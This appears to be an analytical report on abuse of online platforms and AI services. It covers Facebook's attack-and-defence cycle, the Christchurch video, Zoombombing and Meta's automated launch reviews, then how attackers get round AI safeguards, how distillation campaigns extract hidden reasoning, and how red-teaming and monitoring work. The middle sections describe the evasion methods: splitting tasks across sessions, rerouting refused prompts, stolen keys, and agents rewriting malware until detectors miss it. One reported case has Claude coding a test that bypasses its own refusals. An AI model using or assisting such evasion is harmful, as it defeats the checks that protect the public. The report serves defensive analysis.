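| Attack | Facebook has not noticed the attack | Attacker | Shorten the phase, using user reports and searches for unusual patterns |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker | Shorten the phase by building and installing new classifiers quickly |
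| Defense | The response works, and the attacker has not realised | Facebook | Lengthen the phase by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has realised and is looking for a way round | Facebook | Lengthen the phase by relying on clues that are expensive to change |

Early phishers on Facebook sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts to hundreds of the owners' friends. Facebook filtered the text, so the phishers broke it up with punctuation, hidden formatting and images. Facebook then looked at users' spam reports, the IP addresses the messages came from and the odd formatting itself. To get around the address checks, the phishers needed networks of hijacked computers, which cost much more than altering the text.

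Speed matters because these attacks grow as each stolen account gives a phisher more friends to deceive. In one attack that Stein and colleagues graphed, Facebook responded only in the eighth hour. If an attack doubles every hour, responding after six hours instead of eight leaves it a quarter as large. Stein and colleagues would therefore rather have a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. This preference is sensible when a mistake sends a harmless message to the spam folder, but harder to defend when a mistake closes somebody's account.

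Facebook doesn't have to catch every attacker if it can make the attacks unprofitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake account costs a spammer $1 to set up and earns him 10 cents a day. If it survives for 30 days, he makes $2. If Facebook finds it after five days, he loses 50 cents, and he has no reason to make another.

A defender can also reveal too much to attackers. If Facebook showed an error whenever it blocked a message, a phisher could keep rewording the message until it got through. Facebook instead let suspected phishers see their own messages but hid them from everyone else. A phisher might then waste hours before noticing that nobody was replying. But a user whom Facebook wrongly suspects won't know there is a mistake to correct.

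Facebook could test a classifier by not acting on its labels for a small group of users and comparing them with everyone else. If the classifier had labelled certain friend requests as unwanted, Facebook could check whether people in that group rejected them. This shows what would have happened without the safeguard, which is usually impossible to observe. A company can reasonably allow some spam for such a test, but not the planning of attacks on hospitals.

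The Immune System missed most of the fake accounts in a 2011 test described by Gizmodo. Over eight weeks, researchers at the University of British Columbia ran 102 fake accounts that were designed to behave like people and made more than 3,000 friends. Facebook's system flagged only 20 of the accounts, and only because users had reported them for spam. One small test can't show how many fake accounts Facebook missed in general, but it suggests that a fake account had a good chance of lasting if it didn't annoy anyone.

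### Influence operations after 2016

Stein and colleagues attributed the threats Facebook faced to stolen accounts, fake accounts and "creepers", real users who bother others, for example by sending friend requests to strangers. They knew that attackers used fake accounts to "like" things in bulk and make them look popular. They also warned that chain letters could bury urgent information under misinformation, but blamed the letters on gullible users and thought education was the best long-term answer. Facebook had therefore already seen most of the techniques of a political influence operation, but had not planned for an organisation that would use them to change how people vote.

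By April 2017, Facebook had widened its security work from account hacking, malware, spam and financial scams to include attempts to manipulate political debate, according to *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017). During the 2016 US presidential election, people used fake personas on Facebook to draw attention to stolen emails and other private information. A separate set of fake accounts promoted similar themes. People rather than automated programs carried out most of this activity, and some of it required good language skills and knowledge of the target country's politics.

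These operators are harder to deter than spammers because, as Weedon and colleagues point out, their sponsors often care less about the cost of each account or message. A government might accept losing 50 cents on every fake account if the accounts helped its preferred candidate. Facebook could still make the operators' work slower and more awkward. It concentrated on account behavior, such as repeated posts or a sudden jump in posting, without judging the political content.

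Facebook estimated that the operations' posts received less than 0.1% of the total reach of political and civic content between September and December 2016. This is only mildly reassuring, because the estimate includes only accounts Facebook had linked to the operations, and a tiny share of a huge total can still be a lot of people.

The company could have looked for such operations earlier, since the fake accounts were on its own site. Counting abuse by volume probably made them easy to neglect, even though a few hundred fake accounts can matter more in an election than a million spam advertisements. Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist, wrote in a 2020 memo quoted by Type Investigations that the company discounted political abuse because there was so little of it compared with spam.

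Type Investigations reports that Facebook identified one manipulative network in 2017 and removed more than 50 in 2019. By 2021, Facebook counted over 150 removals since 2017. These figures show that Facebook was looking much harder, but not whether the number of operations rose or fell. According to Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), outside partners or public reporting helped the company find at least 10 of the 17 networks covered in the report.

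The operators adapted in turn. EU vs Disinfo summarises Facebook's finding that they moved from big, noisy campaigns to smaller, more targeted ones. Brookings gives the example of operatives linked to the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Facebook pages posed as independent news outlets. They were exposed in October 2019 but were back by December 2020, and one of their outlets now had people on the ground, branded merchandise and a daily podcast. Running a podcast takes a lot more work than running a fake page, so enforcement may well have made their operations more work, but they were willing to do it.

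### Copies of the Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook Live. By then, Facebook knew that people would broadcast violence. Two sources told Type Investigations that after Live launched in 2016, staff worked around the clock to remove videos of suicides, rapes and other violent acts. A source also said that policy and safety teams had recommended delaying the launch, but Facebook denied rushing it.

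Facebook had since built tools for such cases, which Rosen described in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* the week after the attack. AI looked for live videos that might show suicide or other harm, and reviewers prioritized user reports about broadcasts still in progress. Neither measure helped with the attack video. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook fast-tracked reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they mentioned suicide, and this report gave a different reason. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, but people had viewed it about 4,000 times and at least one viewer had copied it.

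Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, reports that Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, and Rosen reports that it removed about 300,000 after they were posted. Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore blocked roughly 80% before anyone on the site could see them. The percentage of all copies can't be calculated without knowing how many Facebook missed. A year later, the Tech Transparency Project identified eight versions still on Facebook in *Broken Promises*, all of which had apparently been there since shortly after the attack.

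Facebook found copies of the Christchurch video by fingerprinting the original and looking for uploads with a similar fingerprint. This works well if people share the same file. But some users deliberately edited the video to defeat the matching, and many others changed it unintentionally by filming a television or recording their computer screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. In the 2011 cycle, an attacker has to notice a defence and work to get round it. After Christchurch, people who were merely curious or wanted to condemn the killer made many of the changes that hindered matching.

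Facebook responded by also matching the soundtrack, which often stayed intact when the picture changed, and by sharing the variants with other companies. Its audio matching was already under way as an experimental project, so the company seems to have known that its picture matching had gaps. A tester could have found them before the attack by filming a screen with a phone and uploading the result. But it would have been very hard to predict that people would try to upload the video more than a million times in a day.

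Detecting the original broadcast was harder. Rosen explains that a classifier needs thousands of examples, but few videos of this kind exist. Scenes from shooting games also look similar to real attacks. With millions of live broadcasts a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce thousands of false alarms, and reviewers could easily miss a real attack among them.

Some people suggested a short delay like the one television stations use. Rosen replied that there were too many broadcasts for this to help, and that it would slow the user reports that alert reviewers to real emergencies. He is probably right, because a television delay is only useful if somebody is watching and can stop the broadcast. Sarah T. Roberts, a researcher at UCLA, has proposed vetting users before they can broadcast live. This could deter some attackers without requiring anyone to watch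 every video, though a killer with a clean record might still pass. Two weeks after the attack, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, admitted that the company had not done enough, according to DW's *Facebook to tighten livestream after attacks* (2019).

### Zoom's new users

Zoom ran into trouble in early 2020 because it had wrongly assumed who its customers would be. It had designed its video meetings mainly for large organisations with their own IT departments, but then the pandemic closed offices and schools. Zoom told users that April that its daily meeting participants had grown from a maximum of about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March. These figures can count the same person more than once a day, if that person joins several meetings. The new participants included pupils at more than 90,000 schools.

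Strangers began joining meetings to shout abuse or show offensive images, which became known as "Zoombombing". A company's IT department might have set passwords and controlled who could share a screen, but a teacher new to Zoom probably didn't know she needed to. Eric Yuan, Zoom's chief executive, told Lev-Ram (2020) of the schools, "We thought their IT teams could help, but we were wrong."

Zoom mostly had to get people to use protections it already offered. *ZOOM 90-Day Security Plan Progress Report* (Calderon-Serrano, 2020) reproduces the company's update from mid-April. Zoom had turned on passwords and waiting rooms, where the host decides whom to admit, by default for free accounts and single paid accounts. It also required passwords for schools in its education programme and added a button that grouped the existing security controls. Waiting rooms made joining a meeting slightly less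 convenient, which was a drawback for a company that had become popular because its meetings were easy to join.

Yuan's statement separates issues that the new consumer users helped uncover from older flaws that journalists and security researchers found. Zoom could have looked for the older flaws at any time. It could not have foreseen the pandemic when it designed the product, but it could still have prevented much of the Zoombombing. The company had announced in late February that it wanted to help, and it was offering its service to schools. The service had hardly changed since its last security review, but it now had different users, so someone could have asked at that point who would choose the settings for a class of eight-year-olds.

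### Meta's reviews before launch

Platforms gradually tried to catch more of these problems before releasing a product. But when Type Investigations asked technology companies in 2020 how they did this, few described a formal process for identifying and assessing risks. Alex Stamos, Facebook's security chief until 2018, said he could not remember ever having time for proactive work there. Facebook explained its process better than most. From 2018, it used teams drawn from different departments to look for risks both before and after they caused harm.

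Facebook could have discovered that it couldn't read complaints in Burmese if a reviewer had asked, before the company added the language to its site, who would read them. A person who had worked with the company on Myanmar told Type Investigations that engineers had added Burmese on the fly, assuming it could only do good. In 2014, the human rights lawyer Susan Benesch warned Facebook staff of a risk of mass violence in Myanmar. She says nobody on staff could read Burmese at the time. Facebook's translation software later turned a post calling for the killing of Rohingya Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow. The company has acknowledged that it was too slow to act.

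Meta, Facebook's parent company, has required privacy reviews for its products since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, according to current and former employees interviewed for *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Human reviewers also considered whether a change could harm children or spread toxic content, and they had to approve it before a product team could launch it. Internal documents obtained by Allyn and Bond showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but would do so if a project involved new risks or the team wanted more advice.

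Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the automated decisions, and that people would still handle novel and complex ones. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. In October 2025, the company cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025).

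There is a good case for some automation, partly because a reviewer bored by repetitive forms is not a very good safeguard. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms. AI can now check a proposal against privacy laws from around the world and point out problems while engineers are still writing the code. Protti says that in most cases the AI makes a first pass and experts check its accuracy. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it.

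Critics worry about which risks the automated system will miss and who decides when to involve a person. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that most product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. The AI system also relies on the product team's answers. The engineers who thought that adding Burmese could only do good would presumably have said so on a questionnaire, and the system might well have reached the same conclusion.

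Random audits are less useful when serious mistakes are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year, automates 27,000 of them and overlooks a serious risk in one automated review in a thousand. That makes 27 serious mistakes a year. If auditors recheck 500 automated reviews at random, they have about a 39% chance of examining any of the 27. They would do better to focus on changes that affect children, countries where the company has few staff, or features that let strangers contact one another.

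Protti reports that AI has improved the reviews but gives no error rates for them. Meta has released some figures for a different task, moderating content after users post it. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against content that breaks its rules, and find 10% more violations. Employees complained that AI moderation handles nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English. Even if Meta's figures are right, they are weak evidence about launch reviews, because a moderator judges an existing post, whereas a launch reviewer has to imagine what people will do with a feature that nobody has used yet. The critics are right that human attention should not be optional in launch reviews, though it probably can be for the thousands of routine changes that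 resemble ones Meta has reviewed before.

### How far the comparison with AI services goes

AI companies face the same basic cycle, and they too can respond quickly and make new accounts harder to get. Hiding the response is harder for them, because someone using a chatbot can see at once whether it has refused, while a phisher on Facebook had to work out whether his victims had received his messages. The provider could secretly give bad answers to users it suspects, but its classifier would sometimes flag innocent users, and an engineer might install faulty code as a result.

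Social platforms and AI companies differ most in what they can see. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a review article based largely on Meta's experience, explains how a platform uses reactions, comments and shares to judge whether a post breaks its rules. The platform can also count how many times people saw bad posts, which measures harm better than the number of posts does. It can show a suspicious post to fewer people while checking it, and delete the post if it breaks the rules.

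An AI provider mostly sees a private request and its own answer. If a fraudster gets a good fake bank letter from Inkwell, he is very unlikely to report it. Journalists and researchers, who helped Facebook find many influence operations, can't browse other people's conversations with Inkwell. Once the fraudster has copied the letter into an email, Inkwell's maker can't delete it or count the people who read it.

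Platforms have similar trouble with private messages, especially when end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading them. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* notes that a company can still run a classifier on the user's phone. But the classifier will usually become less accurate over time, and a company that can't measure its accuracy won't know when to fix it. Lessons from Facebook's private messages therefore apply better to AI services than lessons from its public pages.

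AI providers have the advantage of often seeing an attack earlier than social platforms do. Facebook usually sees a finished post, while an AI provider may see the instructions for writing it. The Chinese dating studio told Claude's personas never to admit they were automated, and its customers saw only the flirtatious messages. A provider that recognises such an instruction can refuse before any message is written, whereas Facebook had to track down hundreds of versions of a video that already existed.

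If some fake bank letters still get through, Inkwell's maker would have to compare its records with the bank's to find out how much harm they did, because the bank has the complaints but doesn't know that Inkwell wrote the letters.

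## How attackers of AI services adapt

If Inkwell refuses a fraudster's request, he can reword it, open a new account or use another company's model. Each of these is an adaptation, a change of method in response to a defence. Phishers on Facebook adapted too, but they had to stay on the site because their victims were there. Someone who wants a fake bank letter needs only a model that writes well, and several companies sell one.

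The fullest record of such changes is the report on misuse of Claude that Anthropic published on September 10, 2026. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to weapons development. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and warns that they are not typical, so they can show that attackers use a tactic but not how often. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigations, which outsiders can't check.

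### Four ways round a safeguard

The simplest way for attackers to adapt is to change their requests. A group in northern Yemen that was building guided rockets and missiles used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but some got through because the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole project. The group later test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, since within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

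Malware developers do much the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT refused. The operator then asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Only someone who already understands malware can break it into harmless-looking parts, so refusals are a much better defence against beginners than against experts.

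Attackers can also send the same request through a different account or route. Many buy access from resellers, who pass customers' requests through accounts the resellers control. Others steal API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. According to Anthropic, thieves can resell a stolen key, use it at someone else's expense, and make their activity look like the key owner's. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys.

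Other providers see the same trade. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026 by Google's threat intelligence group, describes attackers who pool accounts from several AI companies and automatically open new ones. SecurityBrief reported on a later case that Google investigated, in which an intruder broke into a company's cloud account and turned on AI services there.

Customers of these markets can't be sure what they are buying. Anthropic investigated a group that sold cheap "Claude" access, secretly routed customers to a different model, and stole their login details. Google found criminal services that claimed to have their own models but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. An attacker's account of which model they used is therefore weak evidence.

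Switching to a weaker or rival model is harder for a provider to observe, since the attacker leaves its service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a rare case where the provider saw signs of what happened next. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The refusal alone would have looked like a success. OpenAI can't tell whether it made the campaign less effective, and saw evidence of the later campaign only because the user came back.

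Finally, an attacker can divide the work among several models from the start, even if none has refused a request. The Chinese dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. Each provider sees only part of such an operation, and that part may look harmless, so providers have to share what they find. In one case, a report by Anthropic let OpenAI link an operation on Claude to an actor OpenAI had already banned from ChatGPT.

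### Biologists behind resellers

Anthropic's five biological cases are a good test of its original threat model. Its evaluations had found that 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level needed to help an expert do dangerous research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known biological weapons. The people in the five cases, however, were working scientists. Their research could lead to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

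In May 2026, someone requested help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. The applicants wanted to find and engineer changes that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. A classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic still investigated, partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.

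It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised their location and used a zero data retention service, under which the provider does not keep requests or answers. The platform's developers knew refusals annoyed their customers, so they had it send refused prompts to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. It also changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Its developers wrote a pre-launch test that failed if the service sent Claude a prompt Claude would normally reject. Claude wrote much of the code for this after the developers presented it as a remedy for excessive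 refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

The classifier blocked the request, but the project continued. A threat model that stops at the refusal leaves out what the user does next. Anthropic could have predicted before launch that the user would try another chatbot, since frustrated users often do. It could not have known then that this particular business existed or had so many virologists as customers. It learned this after launch only because somebody investigated the blocked request.

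The original threat model held up better in the avian influenza case. A researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. The researcher's plan included introducing mutations associated with airborne spread. All the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judges that Claude mainly gave clerical help with analysing data and planning studies, and that a stronger model could have helped much more.

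That is roughly what the company's safeguards were meant to achieve. But the estimate of limited uplift is Anthropic's own, and someone who sends thousands of messages presumably finds the answers useful. The case also shows that a threat model for a new release should include the older models the developer still sells. If the new model refuses, attackers will try those next, and the developer can test how much help they give.

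Stronger models were available for work whose danger was less obvious. In the third case, a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, and one of them used Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Claude produced the hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistical plans in about an hour. The classifier did not block the work because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge of how these viruses evade the immune system could help someone strengthen one. Anyone who judged the account by its history would have seen the combined activity of all the reseller's customers, not the record of one user.

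In the last two cases, state-supported researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One compiled an atlas of venom molecules and built a system for designing new ones. The stated goals included painkillers, but some of the molecules acted on targets involved in paralysis. The other redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to describe some of the agents vaguely in progress reports. The biological classifier let nearly all of this through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could kill on a huge scale, and these were experts developing new compounds.

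A better classifier trained for the same purpose would not have helped, because the threat model had named a different actor and a different harm. A tester could have found this gap before launch by submitting a toxin-design task and seeing it pass. Actual use showed that state-supported researchers wanted this help and would evade regional restrictions to get it. Anthropic banned the accounts because of this evasion. The company now thinks it can safely offer advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users whose identity and institution it can check. This is sensible for the most dangerous work, although it will shut out some honest researchers at institutions that Anthropic doesn't recognise.

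These cases are weak evidence of how common dangerous research is on Claude. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Copying a model without permission

Some attackers want the model's abilities for themselves and try to copy them through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to copy a model without permission, and says it has disrupted such campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers since February 2026.

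Attackers in these campaigns often seek the model's written reasoning, which can teach a student model more than a final answer can. Anthropic tries to conceal the full reasoning. One developer responded by testing more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Claude rejected the vast majority, but a few techniques worked, and the developer used those in a larger campaign.

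Anthropic gives these totals for five of the companies. The last column shows each total divided by the length of the period, assuming that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns ran for all three months.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
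| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Some of the requests came from people who did not know they were part of a campaign. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as though its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. A grader at Anthropic who read these requests would have seen genuine requests for help from real people.

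Anthropic competes with all of these companies and publishes only part of its evidence for who was responsible, so its attributions deserve more caution than its traffic counts. The practice itself is not in much doubt. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt, under way by early July, to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking into a database or defeating any encryption.

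Copying belongs in a misuse threat model because the student model does not inherit the teacher model's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. A filter for dangerous topics could therefore miss a campaign that spreads dangerous skills.

The copiers adapted to enforcement by switching accounts or models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made its attempts less effective. Its staff turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker.

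Zhipu's retreat is unusually good evidence that a safeguard changed an attacker's plans. It also shows the limits of protecting one model at a time. After Anthropic protected Fable, Zhipu moved part of the work to an older Anthropic model and the rest to a rival. Developers had known about distillation attacks since at least early 2025, so they could plan for them before launching these models, but they could not know which techniques would still work against each new defence until attackers had tried them.

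### Accounts, networks and agents

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This gives a broader view than choosing striking cases. They matched each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the actor posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

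The accounts also changed how they used Claude. Over the whole year, 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. In the second half of the year, tool development became 12% less common. Looking up the accounts on a system, which suggests that the attacker has already broken in, became 8.9% more common.

With this many accounts, the rise from 33% to 56% is unlikely to be due to chance. Better detection is a more plausible explanation, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. It could produce the whole rise even if no attacker changed anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of each group, or 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% of the accounts it catches are higher-risk.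 In the second half, it still catches 20% of the low-risk attackers but catches 50% of the higher-risk ones. That gives 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts, so the higher-risk share is 56%.

Guru and colleagues narrowed the sample further by including only banned accounts with enough detail to map. They compared two groups of accounts rather than following the same attackers over time. If cautious amateurs left and bolder ones replaced them, the figures would rise even if nobody had adapted. The change in activities makes a real shift plausible, but the 23-point rise is a poor measure of its size.

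The study shows that the most dangerous attackers are not necessarily the most skilled or the ones who use the most techniques, as threat models often assume. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28. An espionage campaign from 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Its operators stood out because they had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of the attack by itself.

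OpenAI's reports describe less dramatic changes. The company began reporting in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025. It found that attackers repeatedly added AI to their existing methods, and it saw no evidence that its models had given them new offensive abilities. Some adaptations were trivial. One scam network removed em dashes, which many readers had come to regard as a sign of AI writing.

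A year later, influence operations still relied heavily on older methods. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but they also hired local people, who did much of the centre's published research themselves and apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

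OpenAI mainly sees what attackers type into its products. It can miss attackers who use only a downloaded model, who may have changed their methods the most. It also often has to rely on criminals' own accounts of their success. In one romance scam, messages suggested that the scammers were making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The October 2025 finding about offensive abilities also can't be assumed to hold for the much stronger hacking models of late 2026.

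Google sees different evidence because its investigators also respond to break-ins and examine attackers' servers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports on an operation that Google made public in November. A system the investigators call "exploit_agent" watches for security fixes to popular software, works out what flaw each fix repairs, writes an attack and runs it against systems that don't yet have the fix. Google's analysts believe no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. The stolen data came mainly from French media, entertainment and education websites.

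The system combined leading commercial models with models running on the attackers' own machines, so a provider that bans such an operation may remove only one replaceable part of it. Google did not name the group, and the evidence that it speaks Russian consists of comments in the code. Google called this the first such attack, meaning the first that it has found. These tools are also noisy, so investigators are more likely to find them than to notice a careful group using AI quietly.

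Google's findings and OpenAI's are compatible because agents can supply the skilled labour that a hacking campaign needs, but a model can't simply generate the audience that an influence operation needs. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were more popular.

Attackers can also use agents to adapt. A Russian espionage group described by Anthropic used AI to check whether security products were detecting its malware. When one did, agents rewrote the malware and tried again until the product no longer detected it. Facebook's engineers had the advantage while an attacker was working out how to respond to a new defence, and automation could shorten that period from weeks to hours.

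### What testing before launch can recover

The developer that tried more than 12,000 techniques on Claude searched for a way around the safeguards in much the same way. Its experiment also shows why a fixed test set can't forecast adaptation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of 12,000 techniques each work 80% of the time and the rest never work. A developer that used all 12,000 as a safety test would measure a failure rate of 0.08%. An attacker who ran the same test would keep only the 12 that work and succeed 80% of the time, a thousand times the measured rate, without any change to the model.

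If technique *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the test and works with probability *sᵢ*, then:

failure rate in the test = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ

failure rate after adaptation ≈ the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

The test measures an average weighted by shares that the developer chose, but attackers choose theirs after seeing what works. Even the second line is optimistic, since it includes only techniques already on the list. If the developer blocks all 12, the fixed test will show a perfect result while attackers look for techniques that aren't on the list.

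In adaptive red teaming, testers change their approach based on how the system responds, as an attacker would. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra was adaptive. Such a test can find the thirteenth technique, but the outcome depends on the testers' effort. If one technique in 1,000 works and a team tries 200 at random, it has an 18% chance of finding one. With 12,000 attempts, it would almost certainly find one. Good testers need fewer attempts because they learn from near misses. Even so, a report that the red team found nothing means little unless the developer includes the team's hours, attempts, budget and knowledge of the safeguards.

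Records of real attacks give some idea of the effort a red team has to match. The developer's search took twelve thousand requests, which would have added only 1.2% to the number of requests if it then used the successful techniques for a million exchanges. A test that ends after a few hundred failed attempts would badly underestimate such an attacker.

Strong defences can still wear down determined attackers, as they did when Zhipu retreated from Fable. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed. Google observed in early 2026 that attackers had made no breakthrough against the core protections of leading models and were attacking the software around them instead. Both companies could report only the attacks they noticed, so their accounts would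 omit any attacker who succeeded undetected.

The chikungunya platform needed no such effort, because it never had to defeat the classifier. A developer could measure how many expert hours it takes to jailbreak its model and learn nothing about users who go elsewhere. To account for those users, the developer has to give its red team the same freedom attackers have.

Testers could easily measure the effect of falling back on other models. They could take a long project, send every prompt that the new model refuses to a rival or downloadable model, and check whether the finished work is any worse. The difference would show how much the refusals hinder an expert with several subscriptions. A team testing for divided work needs several accounts, permission to hide its purpose, and weeks rather than an afternoon. Security staff can also try to buy access through resellers and time how long a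 banned tester takes to get back in. Teams can do all of this without waiting for a real attacker, and much of it without the new model.

Before launch, a developer can go through several rounds of attack and defense by fixing what testers find and having them attack the system again. But the testers can't predict how many customers a reseller will attract, which rival will relax its safeguards next month, or when a criminal will publish a technique that used to take weeks to find. These depend on decisions that other people haven't made yet, and some will decide only after seeing the new safeguards.

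## How monitoring after launch works and what it misses

A developer learns what attackers have decided to do by monitoring its service. Suppose Inkwell's fraudster has asked for forty stern letters in a week, each from a different gardening club about an overdue subscription, and adds the bank's name himself. To stop him, Inkwell's maker has to record his requests, notice them, understand them and find his other accounts.

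### From a request to a ban

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, normally for up to 30 days. The logs can contain requests, answers and the labels that classifiers gave them.

Software then looks for anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with the fingerprints of known harmful ones. OpenAI sorts API requests by risk and may hold back an answer while it runs more checks. A customer that keeps sending high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, then loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. The deadline gives an honest company time to find the one bad user among its customers, but a dishonest company can get a lot done before it loses access.

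No single gardening-club letter would look suspicious, but a check of the whole account might show that the same man seems to be treasurer of forty clubs. A person then reads the flagged exchange. Reviewers at OpenAI look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for a more detailed review, or find a violation serious enough for a ban.

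Investigators also look for other accounts belonging to the same person. Inkwell's maker might find that the card used to pay for this account also pays for five others, and that all six log in from the same address. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators attempt attribution, which means working out who is behind the activity, when they have enough evidence. Inkwell's maker can close all six accounts without knowing the man's name, but it helps to know whether he is a bored teenager, who may give up after a ban, or part of a fraud gang, which won't.

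After a ban, Anthropic uses what it learned to improve its classifiers, policies and products, and sometimes warns governments, other companies or the public. Inkwell's maker should at least warn the bank, which can tell its customers.

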